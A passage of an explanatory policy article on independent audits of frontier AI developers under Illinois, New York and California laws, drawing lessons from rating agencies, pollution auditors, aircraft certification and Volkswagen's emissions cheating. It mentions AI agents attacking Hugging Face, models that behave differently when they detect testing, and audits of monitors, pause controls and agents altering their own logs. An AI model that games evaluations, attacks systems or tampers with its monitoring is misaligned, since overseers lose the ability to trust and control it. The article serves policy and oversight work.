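The Commission can also require changes to a model, which an Illinois auditor cannot do. But the EU's duties apply mainly to models that companies place on the market, so it is less clear how far they cover a research model that a company uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. Illinois and New York explicitly ask companies about internal use.

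### Federal moves against state laws

The state laws may not last in their present form. On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that policy, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The order could not repeal those laws. A court would have to strike them down, or Congress would have to override them.

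In late November 2026, National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* was still advising companies to prepare for the law's January start. The voluntary White House accord had not replaced the state laws. In a California State Senate statement, SB 813's author, Jerry McNerney, said the state was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks.

If Congress sets a federal standard but leaves state laws in place, Illinois would let a developer comply with the federal standard instead of its own, but only if the state agency finds that the federal standard requires substantially equivalent incident reports and independent audits. If Congress instead prohibited states from regulating frontier models, this provision would not protect the Illinois audits. Developers would benefit from having one set of rules to follow, but the public would have no replacement for those audits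 unless Congress required its own.

### When the audited company pays

Other industries have relied on paid outside checkers for decades, with mixed results. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged home loans into securities paid rating agencies to grade the securities, and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the grade. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's highest rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies had also relied on models that underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, so the banks' payments do not explain all of the failure.

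Better evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 factories in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

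For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. The auditors later received bonuses for accuracy. They became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

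Illinois uses something closer to the system that failed. It bans payment that depends on the audit's result, which prevents the crudest kind of influence, but the developer still picks the auditor and can pick another next year. Illinois could fix this fairly easily. It already charges large developers a fee to fund the law's administration, so it could collect the auditors' pay the same way and assign auditors by lottery. However, a lottery requires several qualified auditors, and METR has struggled to find enough researchers even for its own work.

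### Scarce experts and familiar tests

Aircraft certification shows what can happen when a regulator lacks staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved employees of manufacturers do much of the certification work on new aircraft. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program could push the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. This happened in two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing had made the program more powerful during development, and an international review in 2019 found that the FAA had not fully understood the change.

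A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who worked on certification. The FAA had reasons to delegate, since those employees knew the aircraft best and commercial flying had become extremely safe under the system. But officials still had to know enough to recognise which changes to review themselves. An AI regulator will have the same difficulty when a developer retrains a model or gives it new tools after an assessment.

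Auditors and regulators can also miss a danger because they keep running the same test. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Researchers found the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

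Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model might learn, without anyone intending it, to behave differently when tested. UK AISI has found models that often consider whether they are being evaluated. An auditor who runs a published list of tests could therefore give a good report to a model that behaves badly in normal use. Checking records of the model's real work would be like testing the car on the road.

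### Licences, lawsuits and rotation

Supporters of mandatory audits can point out that rules in other industries improved after such failures. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The board can fine an audit firm or bar it from the business. Congress also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and limited the lead partner on an audit to five years in a row.

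Licensing would help most if a regulator repeated some of the auditors' work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. California could remove an auditor from its register for breaking the rules, but AB 1405 does not require the state to redo any audits. The Illinois law penalises developers but not auditors that miss obvious faults. An auditor removed from California's register could probably still work in Illinois if it met that state's more general competence requirement.

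Rotating auditors would weaken the ties between an auditor and its customer, but it would also lose the knowledge the auditor has built up, which matters more when the systems are new and few people understand them. Rotating the individuals who lead an audit may be a better compromise than replacing the whole firm each year. None of the American laws discussed here requires either kind of rotation.

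Lawsuits give developers and auditors a reason to look for dangers that are missing from the official list. An auditor that must pay damages for carelessly overlooking a fault can lose more than its next fee. But a victim must usually prove what caused the harm, which is difficult when the evidence is on the developer's computers. Neither an auditor nor a developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so liability is better suited to serious harms that they could pay for, such as an agent emptying a firm's bank account.

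Public reports let outsiders compare auditors and notice one that never finds anything. Illinois requires publication, but the company can redact trade secrets and information that could affect security. The company must explain the nature of each redaction where possible. The state's own annual reports, due from 2029, will combine incidents and omit company names, so readers may be able to see a trend but customers won't be able to use the reports to decide which developer to avoid.

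### An annual audit and a fast agent

Even a thorough audit cannot stop an agent in the middle of an attack. Only controls that are already running can do that. In the September incident at OpenAI, a person began reviewing the breach 18 minutes after it happened, while Illinois and New York allow 72 hours for a report. Reporting can still help officials warn other companies and discover patterns.

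An auditor can check those controls in advance. It can plant forbidden actions to measure how many the monitors catch, and confirm that agents cannot alter their own logs. It can also find out who is allowed to pause a model at night and watch that person do a test pause. Before the July attack, such checks might have revealed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring.

An auditor's chance of noticing such a gap depends on the company's records. Suppose a company switches off a monitor for one week of the year, and the auditor examines ten days chosen at random. The chance that at least one of those days falls in that week is about 18%. If the company keeps a tamper-proof log of when each monitor was on, a simple program can search all 365 days and find the gap. Requiring such a log would probably help more than having the auditor sample twice as many days.

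An annual report also becomes outdated. If a company introduces a new model every two months, there will be six by the next audit, and monitors that worked on the first may miss much of what the sixth does. A law could require a shorter check whenever the company introduces a substantially more capable model, even for internal use, or changes how its monitors work. Illinois requires a transparency report when a company releases a new model to others, but the company's auditor doesn't have to return until the following year.
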